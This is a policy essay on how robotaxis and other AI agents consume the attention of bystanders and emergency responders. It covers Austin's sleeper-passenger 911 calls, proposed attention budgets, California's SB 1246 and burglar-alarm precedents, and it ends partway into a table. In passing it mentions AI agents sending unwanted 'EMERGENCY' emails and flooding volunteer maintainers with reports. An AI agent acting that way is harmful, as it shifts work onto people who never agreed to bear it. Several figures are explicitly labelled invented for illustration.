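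Doing nothing carries a different risk, that of being blamed. A pedestrian who ignores a stuck robot will probably escape blame because they have no duty to help, but dispatchers do have one. Once a remote assistant has called 911, the city is responsible for what happens next. If it sends a slower response to the rare person who seems to be asleep but is dying, the inquiry will start with the dispatcher. Training can also expose an officer to blame, since one who has learned how to move a Waymo can be faulted for failing to.

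Elish extends the idea to other road users. Between 2015 and 2017, Google, whose project became Waymo, attributed all but one of its cars' accidents to human drivers. Many were rear-end collisions, and Elish suggests that the cars may have contributed by driving in ways people didn't expect. That explanation fits today's robotaxis less well, since Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones. It may still apply to the pedestrian in England who nearly tripped over a delivery robot when it braked for no visible reason.

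So far, this is mostly a warning. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and notes that some failures never produce a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The cause emerged slowly, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press reported it. Press coverage of the incidents in Austin and San Francisco has also mostly blamed Waymo rather than the people who had to deal with its cars. But in the best-known cases, the responders handled the cars competently and nobody is known to have died because of a delay. The risk of misplaced blame is greatest in the first days after a death, when there may be a video of the person who tried to help and the company has not yet released its data.

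## How could a deployment budget for bystander attention?

An attention budget is a preset limit on how much bystander attention a deployment may use, with actual use measured against it. Setting one requires knowing roughly how much attention the agents use now and who provides it. For Austin's sleeper calls, published figures and a few assumptions are enough for an estimate. The estimate is small, which is a good reason to set a limit early, while it is still easy to meet.

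### Keeping the account

**Attention cost = uses × requests per use × people involved × (minutes handling + minutes recovering)**

For a robotaxi company, uses are trips, and requests per use is the number of times per trip that a given group of people has to help. The minutes are averages per person. Handling time covers noticing, judging and acting, including the drive to the car. Recovery time is the resumption lag.

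Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the attention required. Different parties control different terms. The operator can make requests less often, the city decides how many people it sends, and training can shorten the time spent handling requests.

The budget needs a separate total for each group whose attention the agents require. Suppose a company saves ten minutes of a remote assistant's work by leaving ten minutes of work to a firefighter. A combined total would stay the same, even though the company had shifted the work to the city.

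### The 99 sleeper calls in Austin

Nobody has published how many responders went to Austin's 99 sleeper calls or how long they stayed, so the minutes in this table are invented. Austin's fire department puts four people on each engine or ladder truck, according to FOX 7 Austin's *City of Austin addresses emergency services spending*. The City of Austin staffs most ambulances with at least a paramedic and an emergency medical technician. One fire truck and one ambulance together bring six responders.

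| Who provides the attention | People per call | Minutes each | Person-hours for 99 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire crew | 4 | 25 | 165 |
| Ambulance crew | 2 | 25 | 83 |
| 911 call taker | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Waymo's remote staff | 1 | 20 | 33 |

The two crews together spend about 248 person-hours, or roughly a sixth of one full-time job over nine months. Allowing each responder five minutes to recover would add 50 hours, though the experiments on interruption give no good basis for the five-minute figure. Waymo pays for the last row, so the bystander total excludes it.

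Six responders per call may be too high an estimate, because in July 2025, partway through the nine months, Austin's chief medical officer reviewed which medical calls need a fire crew. Austin Fire Department's *Public Safety Commission Quarterly Report* (2026) shows that fire crews' emergency medical incidents fell from 14,469 in the first three months of 2025 to 7,854 in the same months of 2026. If only an ambulance now goes to a sleeper, the 99 calls would take 83 person-hours instead of 248. The quarterly drop in fire crew incidents is about 67 times the number of sleeper calls in nine months, so the city can save far more fire crew time by changing its dispatch rules than Waymo could by eliminating sleepers.

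The sleeper calls are a tiny part of Austin's emergency work:

- Austin-Travis County EMS (2026) reports 151,577 direct 911 calls, apparently for 2025. Over nine months, about one call in 1,150 would have been about a sleeper.
- Austin Fire Department's *Public Safety Commission Quarterly* (2026) gives 107,659 incidents for the year to September 2025. If a fire crew went to every sleeper, they made up about one incident in 800.
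- The fire department fills 278 seats on its engines and ladder trucks around the clock. Together, those crews work 165 person-hours every 36 minutes.

Waymo doesn't publish its trips by city, but its mileage allows a rough estimate. By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven 10.7 million of its 170.7 million driverless miles in Austin, or 6.3%. The company reported 20 million lifetime paid trips in Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). If Austin's trips were of average length, the city had about 1.26 million, with one sleeper call per 12,700 trips. The crews' 248 hours average 0.7 seconds per trip.

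It is hard to call this a large burden on the city today, because there aren't many calls. TTNews reports that Patterson, the EMS commander, told the council the calls are "very resource-heavy", and he is right about each one, since two and a half person-hours is a lot of time for waking someone up.

The emergency services have little time to spare, though. At the end of March 2026, 128 of the EMS department's 714 uniformed positions were vacant. The fire department's standard is to arrive within 8 minutes, but in the year to September 2025, one in ten emergency responses took longer than 10 minutes and 25 seconds.

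The number of calls is also likely to grow. Waymo's mileage in Austin nearly doubled in six months, to 21.1 million by June 2026. If the rate per mile stayed the same, those six months would have produced about 95 sleeper calls, almost as many as the first nine months. Waymo was serving more than half a million trips a week across 11 cities in April 2026, and its *2025 year in review* (2025) gives a target of a million a week by the end of 2026. At Austin's rate, a million trips a week would mean about 79 sleeper calls a week nationwide and over 10,000 responder hours a year. Austin's nightlife may make its rate unusually high, but even half that total would justify some engineering effort.

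### When calling 911 is worth it

Let p be the chance that a silent passenger really needs help, H the harm a crew prevents in a real case, and C the cost of sending one. Calling is worthwhile when pH is greater than C, which is the same as H being greater than C/p. If 3% of calls involve a real need, H has to be more than about 33 times C.

With six responders for 25 minutes, C is 2.5 person-hours, so responding to a real case has to be worth at least 83 person-hours, or about two weeks of one person's work. A possible heart attack meets that standard. If the patient has 40 years left to live, saving their life preserves about 350,000 hours. If a crew saved a life in only one real case in 100 (an invented figure), responding to a real case would be worth 3,500 hours on average, counting an hour of life the same as an hour of a responder's work. C should also include the longer waits of other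 callers, but including them would change the answer only if it made C more than 40 times as large.

The 3% is the share of calls that end with a trip to hospital, which is an imperfect measure of need. A passenger who has overdosed on opioids can look asleep, and all of Austin's fire crews carry naloxone, a drug that reverses such overdoses. If the crew revives someone who then refuses to go to hospital, the call looks needless in the statistics. The share can also overstate need, because crews may take a very drunk passenger to hospital as a precaution. Calling is right whether the true share is 1%, which would raise the threshold to 100 times C, or 250 person-hours, or 10%, which would lower it to 25 person-hours, or anywhere in between.

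Given the information remote assistants now have, it would therefore be a mistake to tell them to call responders less readily. Responders' time has to be saved by giving the assistants better information, or by waking the passenger so that no one has to decide whether to call.

### What a better check could save

A robotaxi could do more to wake sleeping passengers before their stop, for example with a loud chime, bright cabin lights and a call to the passenger's phone. If that failed, a sensor could check for breathing, and the operator could send its own worker to anyone who was clearly breathing normally.

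Suppose such a check screens out 80% of the 96 needless calls. About 19 of those and the three real ones remain, for a total of 22. The city avoids 77 responses, or about 192 person-hours. About one in seven of the remaining calls would be real, instead of one in 33, so dispatchers would have a better reason to treat them as urgent.

The danger is that the check wrongly clears someone who is seriously ill. If it misses a share m of the three real cases, it costs 3mH in averted harm that no longer happens. This is less than the 192 hours saved only if m is below 64/H. The answer depends heavily on how often a crew saves a life in a real case, so the table shows three invented possibilities:

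| Real cases in which a crew saves a life | Average harm averted, H | Highest acceptable miss rate, m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 350 hours | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 3,500 hours | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 35,000 hours | 0.18% |

In the middle row, the check can miss at most about one in 55 real emergencies. So a company that advertised only how many false alarms its check removed would leave out the more important number, which is the share of real emergencies the check misses.

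The miss rate would also be hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it is below 2%, an operator would need the check to catch about 150 real emergencies in a row. Austin had about three in nine months, so collecting 150 there would take nearly 40 years. At Austin's rate per trip, Waymo's half a million weekly trips would produce enough cases in about two and a half years. An operator could collect them safely by running the check silently at first. The remote assistant would call 911 as before, the car would record what the check would have recommended, and someone would later compare the recommendation with what the crew found. Recordings of real patients, if hospitals could share them, would speed this up.

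The table assumes that a passenger the check clears gets no help, which is too pessimistic. If the operator keeps monitoring the passenger's breathing and a roadside worker arrives ten minutes later, many misses will become delays. But a delay is more dangerous in a robotaxi than in most places. Austin's EMS dispatchers gave CPR instructions by phone on 614 calls in 2025, and a passenger alone in a car has nobody there to follow such instructions.

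The Collaborative Care Line at Austin's EMS department handled 28,067 incidents in the year to September 2025, about a fifth of the department's 911 calls, and resolved 11,260 of them without an ambulance. This is decent evidence that a city can safely sort calls by need when someone can describe the patient. A sleeping passenger can't describe their own condition, but a remote assistant could report the passenger's breathing and response to noise if the car measured them.

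Closer checks also mean more surveillance of passengers. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes how Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from it. Passengers may reasonably worry that the operator will also use a camera meant to protect them to report them. A sensor that measures only breathing would be less intrusive, and the operator could turn it on only when a passenger does not answer.

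### Interrupting a user and interrupting a stranger

Computer scientists have already worked on a similar decision, in which software has to choose whether to interrupt its own user. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Eric Horvitz and Johnson Apacible of Microsoft Research calculated an expected cost of interruption. The software lists the states a user could be in, such as chatting or concentrating on a document. It estimates the probability of each from evidence such as the person's calendar and computer activity, multiplies it by the cost of an interruption in that state, and adds up the results:

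**Expected cost of interruption = sum over all states of (probability of the state × cost of interrupting in it)**

The software should interrupt the user if telling them now, instead of later, is worth more than the cost of interrupting them. Horvitz and Apacible estimated these costs by asking people how much they would pay to avoid being interrupted in each state of attention.

The same calculation works for a fire crew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crew is at its station 80% of the time, when a call costs 10 units; out training 15% of the time, when it costs 20; and needed at another emergency 5% of the time, when it costs 500. The expected cost of a call is 8 + 3 + 25 = 36 units, mostly from the rare case in which somebody else needs the crew. Leaving out that case would give less than a third of the true cost.

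Software that interrupts its user can learn a lot about that person, but a remote assistant in another state doesn't know whether the nearest crew is busy, and the dispatcher does. So the operator should provide the best possible estimate of p, the chance that the passenger needs help, and the dispatcher should judge how sending a crew would affect other calls. Asking remote assistants to guess how busy Austin's ambulances are would only make their decisions worse.

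A user also experiences both the benefit and the disruption of an interruption, and can turn off the notifications if they aren't worth it. With a sleeper call, the passenger and the operator benefit, while the crew and perhaps another patient bear the burden. Even if the calculation shows that a call does more good than harm overall, it can't show that the people who bear the burden would accept the exchange. And if an operator's software never collects feedback from strangers about how much an interruption disrupted them, the operator can't correct its estimates. A budget therefore needs separate limits for the people outside the deployment, even if every individual call passes the test.

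### Borrowing the error budget

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, use an error budget to limit harm that nobody can completely eliminate. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes the method. A team agrees on a target for the service, such as working 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, about 43 minutes of failure a month. While some of the budget is left, the developers can release new features. If they use it up, they stop releasing features and work on reliability until the service is back within its target.

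For a robotaxi deployment, expansion is the equivalent of a new feature. An operator that exceeds its attention budget could keep serving its current customers but would have to stop adding cars, neighbourhoods or operating hours. It should still release software fixes, because it needs them to get back under the limit.

The budget needs a limit on the rate as well as the total. With only a rate, responders' work could double each time the fleet doubled. With only a total, a small new operator could waste a lot of attention on every trip and stay under the limit. A separate surge limit deals with the worst hour of the year, which the other two would barely register. Here is what this could look like for Austin, with invented limits:

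| | Limit | Where Waymo would stand |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.5 sleeper calls per 10,000 trips | About 0.8 |
| Total | 60 responder hours per quarter | About 119 at the mileage of early 2026 |
| Surge | At most five cars blocking a road for over ten minutes at once | Unknown |

Waymo would exceed both limits for which an estimate is possible. It would use up the quarter's 60 hours in less than seven weeks and have to pause its expansion. If it then introduced a check that removed 80% of the needless calls, its use would fall to about 27 hours a quarter, and it could more than double its mileage within the same limit. A company that wants to grow would therefore have a strong reason to develop the check, even if it paid nothing for the crews' time.

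A pause should end only when the rate has fallen. If it ended automatically at the start of the next quarter, an operator could wait a few weeks and resume expanding with the same problem. The limits should also get stricter as the technology improves, because an operator could come to treat a fixed budget as an allowance and every unused hour as free labour it is entitled to.

Agreeing on the trigger in advance would avoid some arguments. Austin's school district found that Waymos had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times by November 2025 and that software updates had not fixed the problem, so it asked the company to pause operations while children travelled to and from school, The Austin Chronicle reports. These were safety violations, which are more serious than demands on attention, but a budget is meant to prevent the same situation, in which a district has to argue for a pause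 after repeated incidents. With an agreed limit, the two sides would mainly dispute the count.

Google's version has an advantage a city wouldn't have, because its developers and reliability engineers work for the same company, can see the same data and answer to the same executives. A robotaxi company and a fire department have no common boss, and the company loses money by pausing deployment. A voluntary budget might still be useful for planning, but the company would be most tempted to exceed it when it wanted to expand fastest.

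### Why surges need their own limit

Total hours are a poor measure of a surge. During San Francisco's blackout, city staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times. If each call took 20 minutes of one employee's time (an invented average), the calls would take about ten person-hours, the same as four sleeper calls in the Austin example. Both would count equally in a quarterly total, even though the hotline calls all came when the city was trying to manage a power cut and fires.

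A surge limit should therefore apply to a single moment. It could cap the number of cars blocking roads at once, as in the table, or the longest wait on the hotline. The operator could show it can stay within the limit by running drills like those Koopman suggested after the blackout. In a drill, it could send hundreds of simulated requests to its remote staff at once and have city employees call the hotline while the queue is full.

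The response to a breach should also depend on which limit was exceeded. Exceeding the quarterly total by 5% is a reason to improve the routine checks, and a short pause is probably enough. If 50 cars block roads at the same time, the operator needs to find the common cause, fix it and repeat the drill before adding cars.

### A budget for an agent that sends email

An operator can apply the same formula to an email agent. Suppose an agent sends 2,000 messages a month to people who did not ask for them. Each takes 30 seconds to read, and one in 20 leads to ten minutes of work, such as cancelling an order. With these invented figures, the reading and the work each take 16.7 hours a month. Cutting the pointless messages and preventing the mistakes would therefore be equally valuable, though the mistakes are probably much more annoying for the people who fix them.

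The operator could limit the agent to, say, 20 hours of bystander attention a month and two unanswered messages per recipient, and stop it if it sends more than ten urgent messages in an hour. The hourly limit might have blocked some of the Stockholm café's "EMERGENCY" emails. Software can enforce such limits much more easily than a city can control stuck cars, because the mail system can refuse to send the next message.

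The operator can easily count messages, but it can't directly see how long people spend on them. It could ask a small sample of recipients and pay them for answering, or time its own staff doing the same tasks. Both estimates would be imperfect, but better than assuming that messages take recipients no time.

Giving each operator a separate budget doesn't protect someone who gets messages from many agents. If 500 operators each allow their agent one message a month to the same volunteer, the volunteer could get 500 messages a month even though every operator stays within its limit. Curl's maintainers would need a limit on incoming reports, such as a fixed number accepted each week. That would protect their time, but it could delay a report of a real security flaw.

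### Incidents that nobody counts

A budget can only limit what someone measures, and people have undercounted robotaxi incidents for years. By August 2023, San Francisco had received reports of almost 600 unexpected stops by driverless cars. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) called that number "likely a fraction of actual incidents".

Austin's dashboard, which also relies on reports, listed 172 Waymo incidents between July 2024 and early March 2026, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). It may leave out most of the 99 calls about sleeping passengers. Those calls would make up more than half of the total, but accounts of the dashboard don't mention them.

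If a budget relied on complaints, an operator would benefit when people got tired of complaining. Dispatch records and the cars' own logs would be better sources, and comparing them can also help estimate how many incidents both miss. Suppose the city's dispatch records list 60 incidents, the operator's logs list 80, and 24 appear on both lists. The city found 24 of the operator's 80, or 30%. If it found 30% of all incidents, there were 200 in total, although the two lists together contain only 116. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Serious incidents probably end up on both, so the true total would tend to be higher than 200.

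Small acts of help, like pushing a delivery robot out of the snow, don't appear in dispatch records. The operator's data could show some of them, for instance when a robot stops, tilts and then drives on. For the rest, occasional street observation by researchers is probably good enough, because a stable estimate matters more for a budget than a perfect count.

### The temptation not to call

The most serious danger in the scheme is that a limit on 911 calls could also make an operator call too late. In the earlier example, a real case was worth 3,500 hours, so one emergency that goes unreported because of the budget would cancel the savings from 1,400 avoided responses.

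Leaving real emergencies out of the count would help, but not enough, because the remote assistant doesn't know in advance which calls are for real ones. It would be safer to keep the budget out of the decision to call. Remote assistants should follow a medical protocol that doesn't mention the budget, and their managers shouldn't reward them for making fewer calls. The budget should affect only the people who decide how fast to expand and how much to spend on better checks.

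The city should also count responses to sleeping passengers no matter who called. A robotaxi company would then gain nothing under the budget by waiting for a passer-by to call 911. An outside doctor could regularly review a sample of cases in which a passenger didn't respond and the operator didn't call. These measures would reduce the temptation not to call but wouldn't remove it, so a city that can't check those cases should probably limit only stuck cars and leave sleeper calls out of its budget.

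### Whose minutes count for more

The formula treats all minutes alike, but a paramedic's minute during a cardiac arrest matters far more than a pedestrian's minute during a stroll. Separate limits for each group solve part of this problem, because nobody has to decide how many pedestrpedestrians' minutes equal one paramedic's. They also stop an operator from offsetting the time it takes from one group with the time it gives another. Waymo says its riders spent over 3.8 million hours in its cars in 2025 and could use that time to catch up on work or relax. If it could subtract those hours from the hours it takes from responders, it could cause 1.5 million sleeper responses and still report a gain.

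Weighting minutes by wages would be a poor solution because it would value a volunteer maintainer's evening at zero and a low-paid worker's time at less than a well-paid worker's. Counting minutes also understates the loss to a wheelchair user who misses a medical appointment because of a parked robot.

Minutes within one group also differ in importance, mostly because of timing. For example, a city could count a crew's minutes three times when fewer than five ambulances are free. The multiplier would be somewhat arbitrary, but weighting every hour equally is also a choice, and probably a worse one because waits grow quickly when crews are busy. The 248 hours in Austin could have come mostly from crews waiting at their stations or from crews that other patients needed, and the city could probably find out which from its dispatch records.

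## Which rules and charges put the cost back on the operator?

A government can make a robotaxi company do the work of supervising its cars, charge it when other people do that work, or make it publish how much of that work there is. California has relied mostly on the first approach. Its rules should save first responders a good deal of time, but they make companies pay for almost none of the time the cars still take up. Cities have much more experience charging for needless emergency calls caused by burglar alarms than for those caused by robotaxis.

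### What California requires today

A state law from 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, took effect on 1 July 2026 for companies whose cars drive without a human on board. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces its text alongside the newer law that will extend it. A company now has to:

- run a free hotline for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds
- fit each car with a two-way voice link that reaches a person within 30 seconds
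- give police and firefighters access to the manual controls, if the car has any, and train them to use them
- direct its cars to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message

The person who answers the call must be able to stop the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. During San Francisco's blackout, one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold, so a 30-second limit on the wait for an answer could save a lot of time on days like that. But an official still has to make the call and often stay with the car.

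The duty to provide training and manual controls has a similar drawback. It shortens each incident but makes moving the car more firmly the officer's job.

The two-minute rule for emergency areas has more potential, because it can prevent the work. In Austin, the first Waymo blocked an ambulance several minutes after the first 911 call about the shooting, so a message sent right after the call might have kept the car away. But the two-minute limit applies only to how quickly the company instructs its fleet, and a car that is already stuck can't follow the instruction.

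San Francisco's Fourth of July gridlock happened three days after these duties took effect. If manual overrides failed that night, as Mayor Lurie suggested in his letter, the law's guarantee of access did little to help the officers who needed it.

The state enforces these duties mainly through permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can't renew a company's permit or approve an expansion unless the company certifies that it complies. Until this year, the department could punish a breach of its rules only by suspending or revoking the permit, which would usually be too severe for a slow hotline. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced more options in April, including limits on fleet size, location and speed. A regulator could use these limits to enforce an attention budget by capping the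 fleet until the company takes up less of responders' time.

### What SB 1246 adds in 2028

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, after the Assembly passed it 65 to 11 and the Senate 28 to 7. It takes effect on 1 July 2028. Conklin (2026) argued for the bill on behalf of the state's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. Existing law did not require companies to send anyone to a stalled car, and Conklin argued that taxpayers should not pay to move it.

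The new law requires a company to dispatch a technician immediately when a police officer, firefighter or 911 centre asks for one, or when the company learns, "electronically or otherwise", that one of its cars is stuck, blocking traffic or creating a hazard. The technician must have the authority and ability to move the car or have it towed.

The automatic trigger is probably the most valuable part of the law for bystanders, because the car's own report that it is stuck should be enough to set it off, without a call from anyone in the street. The woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos before calling the police would still have lost time, but the company would have had to send somebody before she called.

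A passenger asleep in a legally parked car may not trigger this duty, since the car isn't in anyone's way. But the law also lets a 911 centre ask for a technician. Dispatchers could routinely do this when they send a crew to check on a sleeping passenger, and the crew could leave once it had checked that the passenger was well.

To handle surges, companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they expect, and enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call. Wider telecommunications failures outside the company's control are exempt. In the invented example of 1,000 cars in a blackout, 20 staff would break this rule. The company could comply by hiring more people or by reducing the number of requests, which gives it more freedom than a rule fixing the number of staff would. But it only has to prepare for the maximum it expects,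 so a company that didn't foresee a blackout could again prepare for too little.

When a shared failure immobilises a "substantial number" of a company's cars, the company must also immediately tell local authorities where the cars are and what condition they are in. An earlier draft covered any event that might affect "multiple" vehicles. California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) warned that this could overload responders with notices about minor incidents. The narrower wording avoids that but may miss some surges, because the failure has to arise from shared software, communications, navigation or operations. A company might argue that flat batteries in a traffic jam don't qualify.

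### A fine that good responders prevent

City attorneys and county counsels will be able to sue for two kinds of penalty, and the money goes to the city or county that sues:

- up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch a technician or give notice of a fleetwide failure
- up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs or interferes with emergency or police operations for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician

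The larger fine will rarely apply. The Waymo that blocked the ambulance in Austin was gone in under three minutes, and the queue at Guadalupe cleared after several minutes. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, gives an example from August 2025, but even that one is borderline. A robotaxi got stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. Under the new law, the clock would start only when the officer asked for a technician.

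A city can't collect the $10,000 if its own staff clear the car after 20 minutes, and no officer will leave an ambulance blocked for another ten minutes to strengthen the city's case. The operator is therefore least likely to pay where responders are best at clearing its cars.

The $5,000 penalty doesn't have this flaw, because a company breaks the rule as soon as it fails to send someone, no matter who moves the car. The penalty could change behaviour if cities enforce it. If a technician costs a company $50 an hour (an invented figure), one penalty equals the cost of 100 hours of work. But a lawsuit over a single violation may cost the city more than it recovers, so city attorneys will probably wait until they have several.

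In setting either penalty, the judge considers how serious the violation was, whether it was a repeat and what else contributed to it, but need not consider how many hours the fire department lost. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions fines of up to $5,000 for "other violations", but the enacted text applies them only to violations of the section on technicians and fleetwide failures. A company that has too few remote staff or files its reports late risks trouble with its permit instead.

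### What the critics got removed

Much of the published criticism of SB 1246 concerns drafts that were stricter than the final law.

| | March 2026 draft | May 2026 amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff per passenger robotaxi | At least 1 to 3 | At least 1 to 5 | No ratio |
| Technician's arrival | Within 10 minutes | Within 20 minutes, at least 90% of the time | Immediate dispatch, with DMV guidelines on arrival |

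*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, criticized the March version of the bill. It argued that the state had spent two years preparing rules under the 2024 law and should see how they worked before adding more. It also called the staffing ratio arbitrary because the ratio did not account for how often the cars request help.

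The objection to the ratio is right. If all of Waymo's 3,000 cars were on the road, requiring one remote assistant for every three cars would mean 1,000 assistants, and one for every five would mean 600, instead of about 70. A company that halved its cars' requests for help would still have to employ just as many assistants, so it would have less reason to reduce those requests, even though doing so spares everyone work.

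The research presented to lawmakers didn't support the ratio well either. California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a study by Bogg and Birrell, which found that five to seven automated vehicles is the best number for one person to supervise. With only three, supervisors started to micromanage and mistook normal driving for a problem. But the study was about people who watch vehicles continuously, while Waymo's assistants only answer requests.

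The case against a time limit for technicians is weaker. The transportation committee called a maximum unreasonable because traffic is unpredictable, and a 10-minute limit with no exceptions would have been hard to meet. But the May version allowed for bad traffic by letting one arrival in ten be late. Fire departments measure their own response times in much the same way, so the standard seems fair for a company whose car is blocking the road. The enacted law instead requires the DMV to adopt guidelines by July 2028 that account for location, traffic and fleet size, but it sets no penalty for missing them.

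The committee also removed a provision that would have helped people other than first responders. It would have required companies to clear a car from a traffic lane, crosswalk, cycle lane or disabled ramp within five minutes if the car could still drive, and within 30 minutes if someone had to retrieve it. The committee said it was unrealistic to fine a company when no technician had arrived after five minutes, but the draft already allowed 30 minutes for a car that needed a technician.

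Some of the deleted rules had little to do with responders' time. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which sponsored the bill, argued that jobs created by robotaxis should be in the United States because the cars replace American drivers. Early drafts would have required every remote assistant to live in the country and hold a California driving licence. The final rule covers only people who drive the cars remotely, so Waymo can keep using assistants in the Philippines. This probably makes little difference to a firefighter as long as somebody competent answers quickly.

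### The public cost of enforcement

Rules that move work to operators can create new work for the state. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) reported in May that the March draft would cost the California Highway Patrol about $17 million a year and require 61 new staff. The patrol would have had to certify technicians, approve every manual override system and write training guidelines. It could have charged the companies fees, but committee staff doubted the fees would cover the full cost. The account that would have paid the rest was already running a deficit.

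At the invented price of $400 an hour, $17 million would buy 42,500 hours of a fire crew's time. On the earlier assumptions, Austin's 99 sleeper calls took about 50 hours. California has many more robotaxis, and the bill was also about safety, but it would be hard to justify spending that much just to save responders' time.

The figure does not apply to the enacted law. On 14 May the California Senate Committee on Appropriations revised its estimate to an unknown amount, "likely in the millions of dollars annually", after the bill's author dropped technician certification. Later amendments removed the patrol's role in approving override systems and assigned the training review to the state's police training commission, which may charge manufacturers for the review. By July, the communications committee described the fiscal effect as unknown because the bill had changed so much.

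Those fees are the closest SB 1246 comes to an ordinary charge for public work. They can cover the commission's review of a company's training course, but not the hours that thousands of officers and firefighters spend taking it.

### Texas and Congress

Texas is also tightening its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders there. New regulations require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A response plan can save a fire crew time if it commits the company to sending someone quickly. Austin can't add its own requirements, so it depends on the state to reject vague plans.

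In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin of California has proposed a national version of these duties. He announced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act on 28 July at an event with San Francisco's mayor and fire chief (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies*, 2026). The bill would require standard emergency guides, hotlines and procedures for keeping cars out of emergency areas, according to PolicyRisk's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*. Standard procedures would particularly help firefighters who now have to learn a different set for each company.

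The bill went to two House committees on 3 August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10033 (119th)*, 2026) and was still at that stage late in the month. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. NHTSA's July letter to developers is no substitute for it, because the letter is not binding and sets no performance standard, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out.

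Another bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, could weaken state measures by creating federal rules for autonomous vehicles and limiting the powers of state and local governments. It advanced by 12 votes to 11 in a House committee in February, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Depending on the bill's final wording, a duty to send a technician might survive more easily than a rule about a car's controls, since vehicle design is traditionally a federal matter.

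### What cities learned from burglar alarms

Police departments have dealt with automated false alarms for decades. Rana Sampson's police guide *False Burglar Alarms* (2007) estimates that American police responded to about 36 million alarm activations in 2002, at a cost of $1.8 billion, or $50 each. Between 94% and 98% were false, close to the share of Austin's sleeper calls that don't end in a hospital trip.

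Many cities fine alarm owners for false alarms, typically allowing one or two a year for free and then charging more for each further one. This gives owners a reason to repair a faulty sensor or learn the code, and it brings in some money. But the police still have to respond to each alarm. Cities also usually fine the owner, although the company that designed or installed the alarm may be better placed to fix it. A robotaxi fine would be better targeted, because the fined company also controls the software.

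Salt Lake City went further in December 2000 with a policy called verified response. Police stopped going to ordinary burglar alarms until a private guard or another witness had confirmed that something was wrong. Police responses to alarms fell by about 90%. Guards paid by the alarm companies and their customers now did most of the checking, so the drop doesn't show that alarms became more accurate.

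Seattle adopted a similar policy in October 2024 and accepts audio or video as confirmation. Its police had said that fewer than 4% of 13,000 alarm calls in 2023 led to an arrest or a written report.

Verified response does what critics of robotaxi companies want by moving the work to the business that creates it, without anyone having to send a bill. It would suit stuck cars. A city could ask the company to send its own technician first unless the car is blocking an emergency response or endangering someone. It would also suit a sleeping passenger if the car can confirm that the passenger is breathing normally. It would be dangerous for a passenger who may have stopped breathing, because a patient in cardiac arrest would almost certainly die during the kind of 20-minute wait for police that leaves a burglary victim with lost property.

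### Why billing for emergency help is unpopular

American cities can't always recover the cost of responding to an emergency, even from a party that clearly caused it. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court refused to let Flagstaff, Arizona, recover the cost of an evacuation after a train carrying flammable gas derailed. The court held that the public normally pays for such services unless a legislature decides otherwise.

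California makes drunk drivers who negligently cause an incident pay for the emergency response, up to $12,000. Lawmakers could similarly charge robotaxi operators for avoidable emergency calls, although a passenger falling asleep in a taxi is hardly comparable to driving drunk.

Voters tend to dislike these charges when they might have to pay them. In late 2010, New York City's fire department proposed charging drivers up to $490 when it responded to a crash. Opponents called this a "crash tax" on a service that residents already paid for, and they worried that injured people would hesitate to call for help. The city dropped the plan the following year.

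A proposal in Los Angeles to bill care homes for non-emergency lifts is closer to the robotaxi case. Care home staff sometimes call the fire department to help a resident up after a fall, even if nobody is hurt. A home can predict that residents will fall, and it could train and equip its own staff to lift them. A fee would make that the cheaper option, but staff might then try to lift someone with a broken hip to avoid the charge. The fee should therefore apply only when the crew finds that no medical help was needed, and the home should not have to guess correctly in advance.

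A charge for each call is much more likely to deter a family with little money than a robotaxi company. Suppose a company pays $200 for every call about a silent passenger, and 3% of those passengers need help. If it cares only about money, it will call as long as missing a real emergency would cost it more than $200/0.03, or about $6,700. A dead passenger would cost it far more than that in lawsuits and lost business. The greater risk is probably that an employee will avoid making calls because a manager complains about the monthly bill.

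### A fee per call, a tax per mile or a fixed allowance

How a charge works matters more than how much money it raises. In this invented example, an operator drives 10 million miles a year in a city and makes 100 sleeper calls, each of which costs the city $200. Each of the three charges would raise $20,000, which covers the city's cost. The operator then develops a better check that cuts the calls to 22.

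| Charge | Bill with 100 calls | Bill with 22 calls | Saved by avoiding one call |
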